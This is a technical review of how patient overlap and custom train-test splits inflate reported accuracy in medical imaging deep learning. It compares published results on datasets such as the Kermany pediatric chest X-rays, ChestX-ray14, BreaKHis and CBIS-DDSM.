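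The largest gap in the 2026 experiments comes from segmentation, in which a network outlines a finding instead of naming it. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the sum of their areas, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. In *CTSCAN*, Ivchenko (2026) trained networks to outline fluid around the lungs and two kinds of abnormally dense lung tissue on chest CT. The data were 10,423 slices from 89 cases. The original code assigned each slice separately, so all 89 cases had slices in both the training and test sets.

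With that split, a standard segmentation network reached a mean Dice score of 0.667 over three runs. When trained on 70 cases and tested on ten others, it reached 0.207. A second architecture, U-Net, fell from 0.710 to 0.247. Changing the training objective, or showing the network more slices with rare findings, still left a gap of at least 0.43. Ivchenko did not test what causes the gap, but a plausible explanation is that neighbouring slices have nearly the same outline in nearly the same place, so a network can reproduce most of the correct answer by matching a test slice to a neighbouring training slice.

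The size of this gap depends partly on how the networks were trained and which cases were in the test set. The best tuned versions scored 0.681 and 0.349, which narrows the gap to 0.33, though these were single runs. The patient-level test set has only ten cases, and one is apparently the only case from its source, so the networks had no similar scans to train on. Part of the drop in score may therefore come from unfamiliar scans rather than the loss of overlap.

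### Tiles and cells under the microscope

In pathology, *AI slipping on tiles* (Bussola, Maggio and colleagues, 2019) compared tile-level and patient-level splits on three collections. GTEx had 26,174 tiles of healthy tissue from 83 people, and the task was to classify each tile as one of 11 organs. A heart failure collection had 2,299 tiles from 209 people. BreaKHis had 2,013 images of breast tumours from 82 people and was used for two tasks, separating benign from malignant tumours and distinguishing eight subtypes. The team fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-152 to turn tiles into features, then trained simpler classifiers on those features with ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation.

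| Task | Matthews coefficient, patient-level | Matthews coefficient, tile-level |
|---|---|---|
| Organ (GTEx) | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Heart failure | 0.852 | 0.959 |
| Benign or malignant (BreaKHis) | 0.695 | 0.989 |
| Eight tumour subtypes (BreaKHis) | 0.561 | 0.945 |

These are the cross-validation results for one of the two classifiers, a small neural network. On the separate test sets, the network's gain was similar for the eight subtypes (0.38) but smaller for benign versus malignant (0.19, down from 0.29 in cross-validation).

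Bussola and colleagues report in their abstract that scores "can be inflated up to 41%". This figure matches the gap for the eight subtypes divided by the tile-level score, (0.945 − 0.561)/0.945 ≈ 41%. It is easy to misread as a gain in accuracy, and Tampu and colleagues cite it as "up to 41% higher accuracy". Accuracy on that task rose 28 points, from 67.9% to 95.9%.

Keeping all tiles of a slide together does not prevent patient overlap if one tumour supplies several slides. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour data, often has slides from neighbouring parts of the same tumour. In a slide-level split of 438 of its lung cancer patients, 52 of the 98 test patients also had slides in the training set. For almost every gene, a network that predicted mutations from the slides did much better on those 52 patients than on the other 46. Its results on the 46 were close to those of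 a network trained and tested with a patient-level split.

Overlap had a much smaller effect on images of single blood cells. In *MalariaNet*, Hou, He and colleagues (2026) studied the NIH malaria collection, whose 27,558 cells come from about 200 slides. They trained eight networks, each with three random seeds, under both a cell-level split and a slide-level split, which used the case identifiers in the file names to keep related cells together. Every network scored higher under the cell-level split, where cells from the same slide could appear in both the training and test sets, but only by 0.25 to 1.45 points. The largest gain was for the team's own small network, MalariaNet, whose accuracy was 97.1% under the cell-level split and 95.6% under the slide-level split.

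Most of these gains are no larger than the variation between seeds, and the slide-level test sets have only about 30 slides each. Hou and colleagues therefore rely on the direction of the change, which was the same for all eight networks. They note that the eight results are not independent, because all the networks used the same cells and slides.

Even slight inflation can mislead researchers comparing designs. Under the cell-level split, simplifying or removing parts of MalariaNet lowered its accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points, which seemed to show that each part was useful. Under the slide-level split, the differences ranged from −0.1 to 0.2 points, far less than the variation between seeds. MalariaNet also appeared to match a network 100 times its size under the cell-level split, but it trailed that network by about one point under the slide-level split.

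Hou and colleagues similarly blame leakage for the apparent advantage of a MalariaNet variant on cells from another laboratory. The advantage was 7.0 points after training with the cell-level split and 1.8 points after training with the slide-level split. This conclusion is less certain, because the slide-level comparison varied by about 5.5 points between seeds, too much to rule out a real advantage of several points.

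### Two eyes of one patient

Collections of retinal photographs often have only two images per patient, one of each eye. In *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of splitting these pairs between training and test sets in ODIR-5K, using 3,332 patients and eight labels such as glaucoma and cataract. They set aside 500 test patients. For 362 of them, they moved the left-eye image into one model's training set, replacing another patient's left-eye image, and kept the right-eye image for testing. That model saw no images from the other 138 patients during training. A comparison model trained on none of the 500, and both models classified the same test images.

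On the 362 exposed eyes, the model trained on their fellow eyes had a mean AUROC of 0.925, against 0.913 for the comparison model. On the 276 eyes of unseen patients, that model had no advantage (0.911 against 0.915). Patient overlap would produce this pattern, whereas a generally better model would have scored higher on both groups.

The difference on exposed eyes was between 0.010 and 0.014 in all three repeats, but every repeat used the same comparison model, so the results are not independent. Ullah and colleagues tested only one repeat for significance, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17). The two models also trained for different numbers of passes through the data (12 and 15). This evidence does not support the abstract's claim that the 1.2-point difference is due to "fellow-eye exposure alone".

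A labelling problem in the same collection may matter more than the split. The public release gives yes-or-no labels per patient rather than per eye, and many researchers copy them to both eyes. AUROC was 0.884 when Ullah and colleagues did this and 0.911 when they derived labels from the doctors' notes on each eye. The difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

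### The measurements side by side

The table lists the experiments by size of gain. The scores are accuracies, except in brain tumour MRI (balanced accuracy), chest CT (Dice score) and retinal photographs (AUROC). For chest CT and retinal photographs, the final column gives the share of the gap to a perfect score that overlap closed.

| Images | Source | Data from | Patient-level score | Image-level score | Gain in points | Errors removed |
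|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, outlines | Ivchenko, 2026 | 89 cases | 0.21 | 0.67 | 46 | 58% |
| Heart MRI, disease | Glavaški and Velicki, 2022 | 45 people | 53% | 98% | 45 | 96% |
| Lung CT, with rotated copies | Ashames and colleagues, 2024 | 161 nodules | 69–74% | 98–99% | 25–30 | 94–97% |
| Retina OCT, small collection | Tampu and colleagues, 2022 | 45 people | 60% | 90% | 30 | 75% |
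| Breast tumours, eight subtypes | Bussola and colleagues, 2019 | 82 people | 68% | 96% | 28 | 87% |
| Breast tumours, two classes | Bussola and colleagues, 2019 | 82 people | 87% | 99.5% | 12.5 | 96% |
| Retina OCT, large collection | Tampu and colleagues, 2022 | 5,319 people | 67% | 74–77% | 7–10 | 20–31% |
| Heart failure tiles | Bussola and colleagues, 2019 | 209 people | 93% | 98% | 5 | 73% |
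| Breast OCT | Tampu and colleagues, 2022 | 45 people | 93.5% | 97.8% | 4 | 66% |
| Brain tumour MRI | *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, 2026 | 233 people | 92–95% | 97–98% | 3–5 | 56–70% |
| Malaria cells | Hou and colleagues, 2026 | about 200 slides | 95–97% | 96–98% | 0.25–1.45 | 6–33% |
| Retinal photographs, exposed eyes | Ullah and colleagues, 2026 | 3,332 people | 0.913 | 0.925 | 1.2 | 14% |
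| Healthy tissue tiles, organ | Bussola and colleagues, 2019 | 83 people | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.1 | too few to measure |

Three of the four 2026 experiments in the table found gains of less than five points, but the fourth found the table's largest gain. The experiments differ in their images and tasks as well as their dates, so these results do not mean that newer networks are less prone to the problem.

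### What makes the effect large or small

The models that sorted healthy tissue by organ were right 99.8% of the time on new people, so overlap could barely raise their score. A high starting score does not explain the malaria result, because those networks scored only slightly higher on new people than the brain tumour networks, yet overlap removed at most a third of their errors, compared with more than half in brain tumour MRI.

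The difference may depend on how well a patient's identity predicts the label. In the brain tumour collection, identity determines the label. In the malaria and ODIR-5K collections, recognising a slide or patient only narrows down the label. Blood from a malaria patient contains both healthy and infected cells, and in ODIR-5K, averaged across the diseases, 44% of patients with a disease have it in only one eye. Neither team tested this explanation, but they could do so in ODIR-5K by comparing patients who have the same disease in both eyes with patients who have it in one.

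Tampu and colleagues suggest that harder tasks suffer more from leakage, but they did not test this. Two other experiments come closer to a test because they changed the labels but kept the same collection of images. In BreaKHis, leakage raised accuracy by 12.5 points with two classes and 28 points with eight. In heart MRI, it raised accuracy by 15 points when the network classified people by sex and 45 points when it classified them by disease. Image-level accuracy stayed above 95% in all four cases, while accuracy on new patients was much lower on the harder tasks. Harder tasks therefore seem to show more inflation mainly because accuracy on new patients is lower, which leaves more room for leakage to raise it. But a task with more classes also has fewer patients in each, which could have contributed.

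The gap also depends on the number of people, and it widened when Yagis and colleagues cut one of their datasets from 200 people to 34. The OCT results fit this pattern, with a gain of 30 points in the dataset of 45 people and 7 to 10 points in the dataset of 5,319, but the two datasets also cover different diseases.

The number of images per person matters less once there are more than a few, because nearly every test image then has another image of the same person in the training set, and further images can only add closer matches. The breast OCT collection has about 411 images per person and the small retina collection about 72, yet the gain from patient overlap was seven times as large for the retina collection. None of these experiments varied only the number of images per person.

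Patient overlap should also inflate results more when a patient's images are more alike, and neighbouring slices are more alike than a person's two eyes. The evidence is indirect and comes from copied images, the extreme case. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, removing the links between training and test images lowered the small classifiers' scores by 3.9 to 9.6 points on test images with a copy in training, somewhat more than on test images that shared only a patient with the training set.

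In the malaria experiment, the three largest networks had all been pretrained on ordinary photographs, and they gained least from patient overlap. Hou and colleagues retrained them from scratch to test whether pretraining had reduced the gain. Without pretraining, the gain rose from 0.25 to 0.75 points for ResNet-18 and from 0.39 to 0.97 for MobileNetV2, but only from 0.47 to 0.56 for EfficientNet-B0. These changes are small compared with the variation between random seeds, so the effect of pretraining is uncertain and may depend on the network.

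So many factors affect the inflation that subtracting a standard amount can't correct a published image-level score. MalariaNet's score fell from 97% under the cell-level split to 96% on new slides, while the heart MRI network's fell from 98% to 53% on new patients.

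## Pooling and re-splitting the Kermany chest X-ray dataset

The pneumonia accuracies of 98.8% and 85.8% compared at the start both come from the Kermany dataset, which Daniel Kermany and colleagues released in 2018. It contains 5,856 chest X-rays of children aged one to five, taken during routine care at Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China. The release includes an official split, and *Pneumonia Detection on chest X-ray images* (2023) gives its class counts.

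| Official part | Normal | Pneumonia | Total | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,341 | 3,875 | 5,216 | 74.3% |
| Validation | 8 | 8 | 16 | 50.0% |
| Test | 234 | 390 | 624 | 62.5% |
| All images | 1,583 | 4,273 | 5,856 | 73.0% |

Many researchers replace this split with their own. *Lightweight Weighted Average Ensemble Model for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-Ray Images* (2025) describes several earlier studies that used 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and one that used 90% for training and 10% for testing.

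### Why researchers redraw the split

With 16 validation images, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 6.25 points, so the set is nearly useless for choosing between networks or deciding when to stop training. Roy Choudhury (2026) gave this reason in *Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays* for a new stratified split, which divided the 5,216 official training images 80/10/10 and left the official test set unused. Like full pooling, this split takes training and test images from a single pool.

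The parts of the official split also have different class proportions, which stratified re-splitting makes equal. The official test set has only 234 normal images, so a measured specificity of 63% could be off by about 6 percentage points either way by chance alone.

Hashmi, Katiyar and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pneumonia Detection in Chest Xray Images Using Deep Transfer Learning*, objected to the proportion of images in the training and test sets. They shuffled all the images together and put 700 in a new test set, which raised the test share only slightly, from 10.7% in the official split to 12%.

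Researchers can fix the validation set by drawing a new one from the official training images, without re-splitting the test set. Vangala and colleagues drew 770 validation images this way, keeping related images together, and removed only six exact duplicates from the test set. PneumoniaMNIST, a repackaged version of the dataset, seems to do the same. *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* reports that it has 4,708 training, 524 validation and 624 test images.

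### A stratified 80/20 redraw, step by step

Suppose a researcher pools all 5,856 images and randomly assigns 20% of the normal images and 20% of the pneumonia images to the test set. The test set then has 317 normal and 855 pneumonia images, 1,172 in total. *Pneumonia detection with QCSA network on chest X-ray* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used a test set of exactly this size.

About 499 of the 624 official test images move into the training set. The other 125 stay in the test set but make up only 11% of it, and the remaining 1,047 or so images come from the official training and validation parts. The redraw therefore enlarges the test set and replaces most of its original images with ones from the pool that supplied the training images, which can affect the score in several ways.

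### Patient overlap

Re-splitting the pooled dataset image by image can put the same child in both the training and test sets. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* (Ouerhani, Hadidi and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,257 patient identifiers for the 5,856 images, or 1.8 images per patient. These totals limit the possible overlap. If the images are spread as evenly as possible, no patient has more than two, and an 80/20 re-split leaves about 71% of test images with another image of the same patient in training. If most patients have one image and a few have many, the share falls towards 44%.

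The official split may also contain overlap. Ouerhani and colleagues found identifiers that occur in both the official training and test parts, though they did not report how many. *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning*, however, describes PneumoniaMNIST as keeping all images of a subject in the same part. The disagreement may come from the file names, which according to Vangala and colleagues contain "a patient or study identifier", so matching identifiers may not always mean the same child.

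Vangala and colleagues' search for near-duplicates can't settle whether re-splitting puts X-rays of the same child in both the training and test sets, because two such X-rays may differ too much to count as near-duplicates. It does show that copied images are a minor issue. It found 26 exact duplicates in the training set and six in the test set. After a random 80/20 re-split, at most about ten of the 1,172 test images would have an exact copy in the training set.

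Patient overlap is probably not the main reason for high scores on pooled data. Ouerhani and colleagues pooled the official parts but kept all of each patient's images in either the new training set or the new test set. Their method was still 97.59% accurate on 541 images from 326 test patients.

### Telling training images from test images

Re-splitting the pooled images also removes any systematic difference between the official splits. Vangala and colleagues measured that difference with a partition classifier, a model that predicts which split an image came from.

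They first ran every image through a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, which turned each X-ray into a list of numbers. They then labelled each image "training pool" or "official test" and used five-fold cross-validation to test how well a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, could predict that label from the numbers.

If the official test set were a random sample from the same pool, the classifier could do no better than guess, and its AUROC would be about 0.5. Its AUROC was 0.697 overall, 0.898 for normal images alone, and 0.664 for pneumonia images alone.

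The team ran two controls. After they shuffled the "training" and "test" labels, the AUROC fell to 0.503, so the method does not find differences where there are none. When they compared their own training and validation sets, both drawn from the official training set, the AUROC was 0.542.

The official test set has a larger share of normal images than the training set, which could help the classifier tell the two apart slightly better. But a classifier given only the true diagnosis would reach an AUROC of just 0.56, and the results within each class don't depend on the class proportions.

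A detectable shift does not necessarily affect the score. A similar test in *Failing Loudly* (2018) found a shift in the original split of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. A further check classed that shift as harmless. In the Kermany dataset, however, the shift is largest in the class where the networks do worst, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it affects the score. All nine networks that Vangala and colleagues trained had a sensitivity of at least 88% on the official test set but a specificity of no more than 67%. Nobody can trace the shift's origin from the release, which lacks information about how the hospital acquired and selected the images.

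A random re-split mixes images from the official training and test sets across the new ones. A classifier trained to predict which set an image belongs to should then score about 0.5, and the networks are no longer tested on normal images that differ from the ones they trained on.

### Predicting the diagnosis from the file

Vangala and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict the diagnosis without any image content. For each file they recorded the pixel dimensions, aspect ratio, file size, bytes per pixel, colour mode and the tables that control how much detail JPEG compression discards. They then trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict "normal" or "pneumonia" from these properties.

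The file-only model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation within the training pool. When the team fitted it on the whole pool and ran it on the official test set, its balanced accuracy was 0.496, no better than guessing.

The normal and pneumonia files in the training pool must therefore differ systematically in how they were stored or processed. The rule that separates the two classes in the training pool is useless on the official test set. If the dataset were pooled and re-split, the rule would work on most test images, because most of them would come from the training pool.

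Vangala and colleagues did not run the file-only model on a pooled split, but their results allow a rough estimate of its accuracy. In the 80/20 redraw above, about 85% of the normal test images and 91% of the pneumonia test images come from the official training and validation parts. If the model classified 99.2% of these correctly and performed at chance on the rest, its balanced accuracy would be about 93%. It might do better, because its training set would include files from the official test part.

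A neural network receives only pixels, but some file properties affect them. For example, squeezing a wide image into a square makes the chest look narrower, and strong compression removes fine detail. PneumoniaMNIST avoids the squeezing by cropping each image to a square before resizing it.

The file-only test does not show that any network uses these traces, as Vangala and colleagues acknowledge. Their vision transformer, trained on the official training part, reached an AUROC of 0.974 on the official test set, where the file rule fails, so it must have learned a good deal about the X-rays themselves. The team also estimated how much the pixels outside the child's body influenced a network's output. On average, these pixels accounted for 34.5% of the influence for images that the network classified as pneumonia and 17.0% for those it classified as normal. This could mean that the network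 relies on borders or markings, but such estimates are hard to interpret, and the team presents them only as a description.

### A new class mix

Accuracy depends on how common each class is. If π is the share of test images that show pneumonia, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\pi\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)\times\text{specificity}.$$

Vangala and colleagues' vision transformer had a sensitivity of 0.996 and a specificity of 0.626. Pneumonia images make up 62.5% of the official test set, so the formula gives an accuracy of 0.625 × 0.996 + 0.375 × 0.626 ≈ 0.857, which matches the reported 0.858 apart from rounding. They make up 73.0% of the pooled dataset, where the accuracy would be 0.730 × 0.996 + 0.270 × 0.626 ≈ 0.896.

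The new class mix therefore raises the model's accuracy by almost four percentage points, although its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged and its balanced accuracy stays at 0.811. The gain in accuracy equals the change in the pneumonia share multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and specificity, so it is zero when the two are equal.

### A cut-off that no longer has to transfer

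The high sensitivity and low specificity depend partly on the cut-off for calling an image "pneumonia". Vangala and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best balanced accuracy on their validation images. On the official test set, this raised balanced accuracy by an average of 9.0 points over the default cut-off of 0.5, but the networks could have scored much higher.

The nine networks averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.787 with the cut-off chosen on the validation images. Choosing it on the test labels would have given 0.870. That is not a valid way to evaluate a model, but the difference shows how much accuracy the networks lost because the cut-off did not suit the new images. The team then set the cut-off so that the share of images called "pneumonia" matched an assumed share in the test set. This gave 0.863 without test labels, but it would work in a hospital only with a reliable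 estimate of how common pneumonia was there.

The team also tried to correct the networks' probabilities, using the validation images to bring them closer to the networks' actual accuracy. On the official test set, this reduced the average mismatch only from 17.2 to 16.9 points, and the mismatch grew in 9 of 26 runs.

Pooling and re-splitting the dataset draws the validation and test images from the same mix, so a cut-off that suits one set should suit the other. The resulting score therefore doesn't reflect the difficulty of choosing a cut-off that also works on a different mix of images, which the official test set exposes.

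### Labels with one check fewer

According to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, two expert physicians graded the images and a third checked the evaluation set for errors. If "evaluation set" means the official test set, the third physician checked only about 11% of the images in a redrawn test set.

Wrong labels in the test set probably lower the score slightly, because a model loses a point when it gives the correct diagnosis for a mislabelled image. They could also raise the score if the model has learned the same labelling mistakes from the training images. The size of the effect depends on how many errors the third expert found, which the dataset description does not give.

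### The published scores

The table lists accuracies by where the test images came from. Vangala and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Stephen and colleagues as another example of pooling. Togunwa, Babatunde and colleagues (2025) report a second recent result on the official test set in *Detection of pneumonia in children through chest radiographs using artificial intelligence*.

| Study | Test images | Accuracy |
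|---|---|---|
| Stephen and colleagues, 2019 | new split of the pooled images | 93.7% |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | new split of the pooled images | 94.5% |
| Ouerhani and colleagues, 2026 | new patient-level split of the pooled images | 97.6% |
| Hashmi and colleagues, 2020 | new split of the pooled images | 98.4% |
| Kundu and colleagues, 2021 | five-fold cross-validation on the pooled images | 98.8% |
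| Roy Choudhury, 2026 | new split of the official training images | 99.4% |
| Vangala and colleagues, 2026 | official test set | 85.8% |
| Togunwa and colleagues, 2025 | official test set | 86% |

The two pooled scores that Vangala and colleagues discuss, 0.937 and 0.988, are 8 and 13 points higher than their own 0.858. These differences do not measure the effect of leakage, because Kundu and colleagues used different networks and training from Vangala and colleagues, Stephen and colleagues trained a small network from scratch, and the cut-offs and class proportions also differ. Ouerhani and colleagues describe the 0.937 as a validation accuracy, so it may not come from a separate test set.

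The two scores on the official test set aren't quite comparable, because Togunwa and colleagues monitored their model's performance on that set during training, which could have made their result slightly too high. Their errors still follow the same pattern as Vangala and colleagues'. The model detected 98% of pneumonia cases, but its reported precision (the share of "pneumonia" predictions that were correct) implies a specificity of about two thirds.

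In other published results, accuracies on the official split overlap with those on re-split data, so a score of 94% could come from either. *Lightweight Weighted Average Ensemble Model for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-Ray Images* cites a study that used an 80/10/10 split and reached only 90.54%. Ouerhani and colleagues compared their method with studies that, by their account, all used the official split and reported accuracies from 84.12% to 96.39%.

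Comparing the same architectures removes one difference between the studies. Roy Choudhury and Vangala et al. both used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, pretrained on ordinary photographs, and trained each network in two ways. In the "frozen" version, only the final classifier learned from the X-rays, while in the "fine-tuned" version, some or all of the pretrained layers did too. The table uses balanced accuracy, so the class mix does not affect the gap.

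| Network | New split of official training images (Roy Choudhury) | Official test set (Vangala and colleagues) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, frozen | 90.6% | 78.2% | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 99.4% | 82.8% | 16.6 |
| DenseNet-121, frozen | 93.1% | 83.5% | 9.6 |
| DenseNet-121, fine-tuned | 98.5% | 77.5% | 21.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0, frozen | 92.6% | 69.7% | 22.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0, fine-tuned | 95.9% | 78.4% | 17.5 |

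Most of the gap for fine-tuned ResNet-50 comes from normal images. Roy Choudhury's version raised a false alarm on one of 135 normal images, a specificity of 99.3%, while Vangala and colleagues' version had a specificity of 67.1%. The cut-off can't explain the whole gap, because the AUROC was also higher under the new split (0.999 against 0.949).

The gaps are large and all in the same direction, so they are hard to attribute to architecture, but they still combine several effects. Roy Choudhury assigned images individually, so the same patient can appear in both the training and test sets, and the test images share the file patterns of the training pool. Roy Choudhury also fine-tuned only the last two blocks of layers, whereas Vangala and colleagues retrained every layer.

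On the official test set, switching from frozen to fine-tuned networks changed AUROC by 0.044 on average and by as much as 0.103. Vangala and colleagues argue that this effect is larger than that of architecture, which they report as a range of 0.026 across the eight pretrained networks. But the values in their results table range from 0.893 for EfficientNet-B0 to 0.974 for the vision transformer, a difference of 0.081. Their data therefore show that training method and architecture both matter, but not that training method matters more.

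The split can also change the apparent benefit of a training method. Fine-tuning DenseNet-121 raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points in Roy Choudhury's experiment but lowered it by 6 points in Vangala and colleagues' experiment. This may be because fine-tuned networks learn more features specific to the training pool, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to test that explanation.

### One method under both splits

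The cleanest measurement would be to train the same network with the same settings on both splits, repeat each run with several random seeds, and report balanced accuracy and AUROC. Ouerhani and colleagues come closest. They extract image features with two pretrained networks, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2, keep the 1,000 most informative, and pass them to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin.

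On their patient-level redraw, the method detected 98.33% of pneumonia cases and correctly classified 96.13% of normal images. They report that on the official test set it detected every pneumonia case and was more accurate than all the earlier studies in their comparison, the best of which reached 96.39%. To beat that figure with no missed pneumonia, the method could have misclassified at most 22 of the 234 normal images, a specificity of at least 90.6%. Its accuracy on the official test set would then be at most 1.2 points below the 97.59% from the redraw, and might exceed it.

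This is evidence against the idea that the official test set always produces scores in the mid-80s. It is hard to reconcile with Vangala and colleagues' results, in which none of nine networks had a specificity above 67%. A better method might explain the difference, but so might the way the researchers ran this test. They do not make clear whether they retrained the two feature networks on only the official training images. If they reused networks from the patient-level redraw, those networks had already trained on most of the official test images, since 90% of the collection was in that training set. Repeating the experiment with newly trained networks would settle the question.

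### Arguments for and against pooling

Pooling makes the accuracy estimate more precise. At an accuracy of about 86%, the margin of error is roughly ±2.8 percentage points with the 618 official test images left after removing duplicates. It falls to ±2.0 points with the 1,172 test images from a new 80/20 split, and to ±0.9 if cross-validation produces a prediction for all 5,856 images. The true margins are somewhat wider, because several images may come from one child.

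Repeating the split also shows how much the result depends on which images are chosen for testing. *Classification of pediatric pneumonia using chest X-rays by functional regression* (2020) describes 200 random splits of the 5,216 official training images, each with 350 normal and 350 pneumonia images for testing, and argues that this makes the result less vulnerable to sampling bias. In *Ensembles of Convolutional Neural Network Models for Pediatric Pneumonia Diagnosis*, Liz, Tagarro and colleagues (2021) drew five test sets from a different, smaller collection of 950 X-rays. The AUROC of their combined networks ranged from 0.87 to 0.92, so a single test set could have given either figure.

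But repeating the split can't correct a flaw that all the splits share. All 200 take both training and test images from the official training part, where file properties alone predict the diagnosis almost perfectly. The file-only model would score close to 99% on nearly every split, with a narrow error bar. That error bar would measure how much the score varies within the pool, but not how far it might fall on other images. Liz and colleagues kept the official training and test parts when they moved on to the Kermany dataset. Researchers who keep them can still measure uncertainty by resampling the test cases, as Vangala and colleagues did, and by training with several random seeds.

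A stronger argument for pooling is that the official test set is odd for undocumented reasons. Its normal images may differ because someone exported them with other software, and low specificity would then be weak evidence of how the model performs in a clinic. *Multi-Label Classification of Chest X-ray Abnormalities Using Transfer Learning Techniques* replaced the official ChestX-ray14 split on similar grounds. If some children appear in both official sets, re-splitting by patient would also remove that overlap.

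However, a diagnostic model will also have to process images from other software and scanners. If its false alarms increase sharply after an undocumented change within one dataset, it is unlikely to be reliable when similar changes occur at a new hospital. Pooling removes the dataset's only test of this.

The official test set is a poor substitute for data from another hospital. When Togunwa and colleagues ran their model on 190 X-rays from two centres in Ibadan, Nigeria, its accuracy fell from 86% on the official test set to 58%. Always answering "pneumonia" would have scored 51%. On the official test set, most of the model's errors were false alarms and it missed only about 2% of pneumonia cases, but in Ibadan it missed 50 of 97. The researchers suspect the drop came from differences in imaging equipment and protocols between Nigeria and the United States. They say the training data came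 from the United States, but the hospital that supplied those X-rays is in Guangzhou, China. Different doctors also graded the Nigerian images, so part of the drop may come from a different standard for pneumonia.

Researchers can combine the two approaches by comparing methods on repeated patient-level splits of the official training set, then running the chosen model once on the official test set. If the test score differs widely from the earlier scores, as it probably would for many of the networks above, researchers learn something about the model that a pooled score would have hidden.

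## Official test sets and custom splits in other benchmarks

A custom split can change the score even when no patient appears in both the training and test sets. The Kermany results suggested this but mixed several effects. Larger collections allow cleaner comparisons because researchers have run the same network on an official test set and on new patient-level splits.

### Chest X-rays: ChestX-ray14

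ChestX-ray14 labels each X-ray with up to 14 findings, such as a mass or fluid around the lungs (effusion), and studies usually report the AUROC averaged over all 14. Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues (2019) report in *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* that the dataset's creators first released the images without a split, so research groups made their own. For pneumonia detection, *CheXNet* (2017) used a random split with only 420 test images, from 389 patients who were not in the training set. It also reported the best results so far on all 14 findings, but the studies used for comparison had different splits. Some groups split by image, which can put the same patient in both the training and test sets because the collection averages 3.6 images per patient.

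The creators later released an official split. *ReuScope* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked its lists and found no patient identifier from the test set in the training and validation set. The training and validation set has 86,524 images from 28,008 patients, or about 3.1 per patient, and the test set has 25,596 images from 2,797 patients, or about 9.2 per patient.

Two teams each tested a network on both the official split and random patient-level splits. *Learning to recognize Abnormalities in Chest X-Rays with Location-Aware Dense Networks* (Gündel, Grbic and colleagues, 2018) used a DenseNet-121 and gave detailed results for one random split. Baltruschat and colleagues used a modified ResNet-50 that also received the patient's age and sex and the direction of the X-ray, and they averaged results over five random splits. The table shows AUROCs for six of the findings and the average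 over all 14.

| Finding | Gündel, official | Gündel, redraw | Baltruschat, official | Baltruschat, five redraws (± SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.828 | 0.885 | 0.818 | 0.873 ± 0.003 |
| Consolidation | 0.745 | 0.806 | 0.742 | 0.800 ± 0.007 |
| Pneumonia | 0.731 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.767 ± 0.015 |
| Infiltration | 0.709 | 0.716 | 0.694 | 0.700 ± 0.007 |
| Fibrosis | 0.818 | 0.820 | 0.800 | 0.789 ± 0.005 |
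| Hernia | 0.896 | 0.941 | 0.916 | 0.896 ± 0.044 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.795 | 0.822 |

The redraws raised the average by 3.4 and 2.7 points. Patient overlap can't explain the increase, because no patient appears in more than one part of any of these splits. A new class mix can't explain it either, because AUROC does not depend on how common a finding is. The increase is also not just a lucky draw, because the AUROC for effusion had a standard deviation (SD) of only 0.003 across Baltruschat and colleagues' five redraws but was 0.055 lower on the official test set. The score for hernia does vary widely from draw to draw, because only 227 images in the whole collection show one, and the two teams found gaps in opposite directions.

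Gündel and colleagues suspect that incomplete labels lower the scores. The dataset's creators extracted the labels automatically from radiology reports, and doctors often order a follow-up X-ray to check one thing, such as whether a collapsed lung has re-expanded. The report may then omit other visible findings, and a model that detects them is marked wrong. A test set with nine images per patient contains many follow-ups. Its patients are probably also sicker than average, which could make their X-rays harder to interpret. Neither team tested these explanations separately.

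If missing labels are the main cause, the official score is too low, which is a reason to replace the split. *Multi-Label Classification of Chest X-ray Abnormalities Using Transfer Learning Techniques*, published in 2023, replaced it because the official test set has about three times as many images per patient as the training set. The researchers drew one new split with a single random seed, reached an average AUROC of 0.843 and compared it with other groups' published scores. They called their choice of EfficientNet the key factor in outperforming earlier models. But Gündel and colleagues' older DenseNet-121 had already scored 0.841 on a patient-level redraw, compared with 0.807 on the official split, so the change of split could explain nearly all of the apparent progress. The 2023 paper describes its new split as better balanced but does not say whether all of a patient's images stay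 in the same set.

The same problem affects comparisons with *CheXNet*, which also used a DenseNet-121 and had an AUROC of 0.768 for pneumonia. Gündel and colleagues' network looks clearly worse than CheXNet on the official split (0.731) and about equal on their redrawn split (0.765).

### Mammograms: CBIS-DDSM

The gap is wider in CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of 3,103 mammograms from 1,566 women, with 645 images in the official test set. The task is to tell malignant from benign findings. *Deep Learning to Improve Breast Cancer Detection on Screening Mammography* (Shen, Margolies and colleagues, 2019) used a random split, and its best single network reached an AUROC of 0.88.

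In January 2018, after Li Shen had posted the code and trained models online, a user tested three of the models on the official test images. *Inconsistent results on DDSM testset* (taijizhao, 2018), posted on the project's code page, reported AUROCs of 0.69, 0.75 and 0.71, while Shen had reported 0.86, 0.83 and 0.85. The user had expected scores higher than Shen's, thinking that some of these images must have been in Shen's training set.

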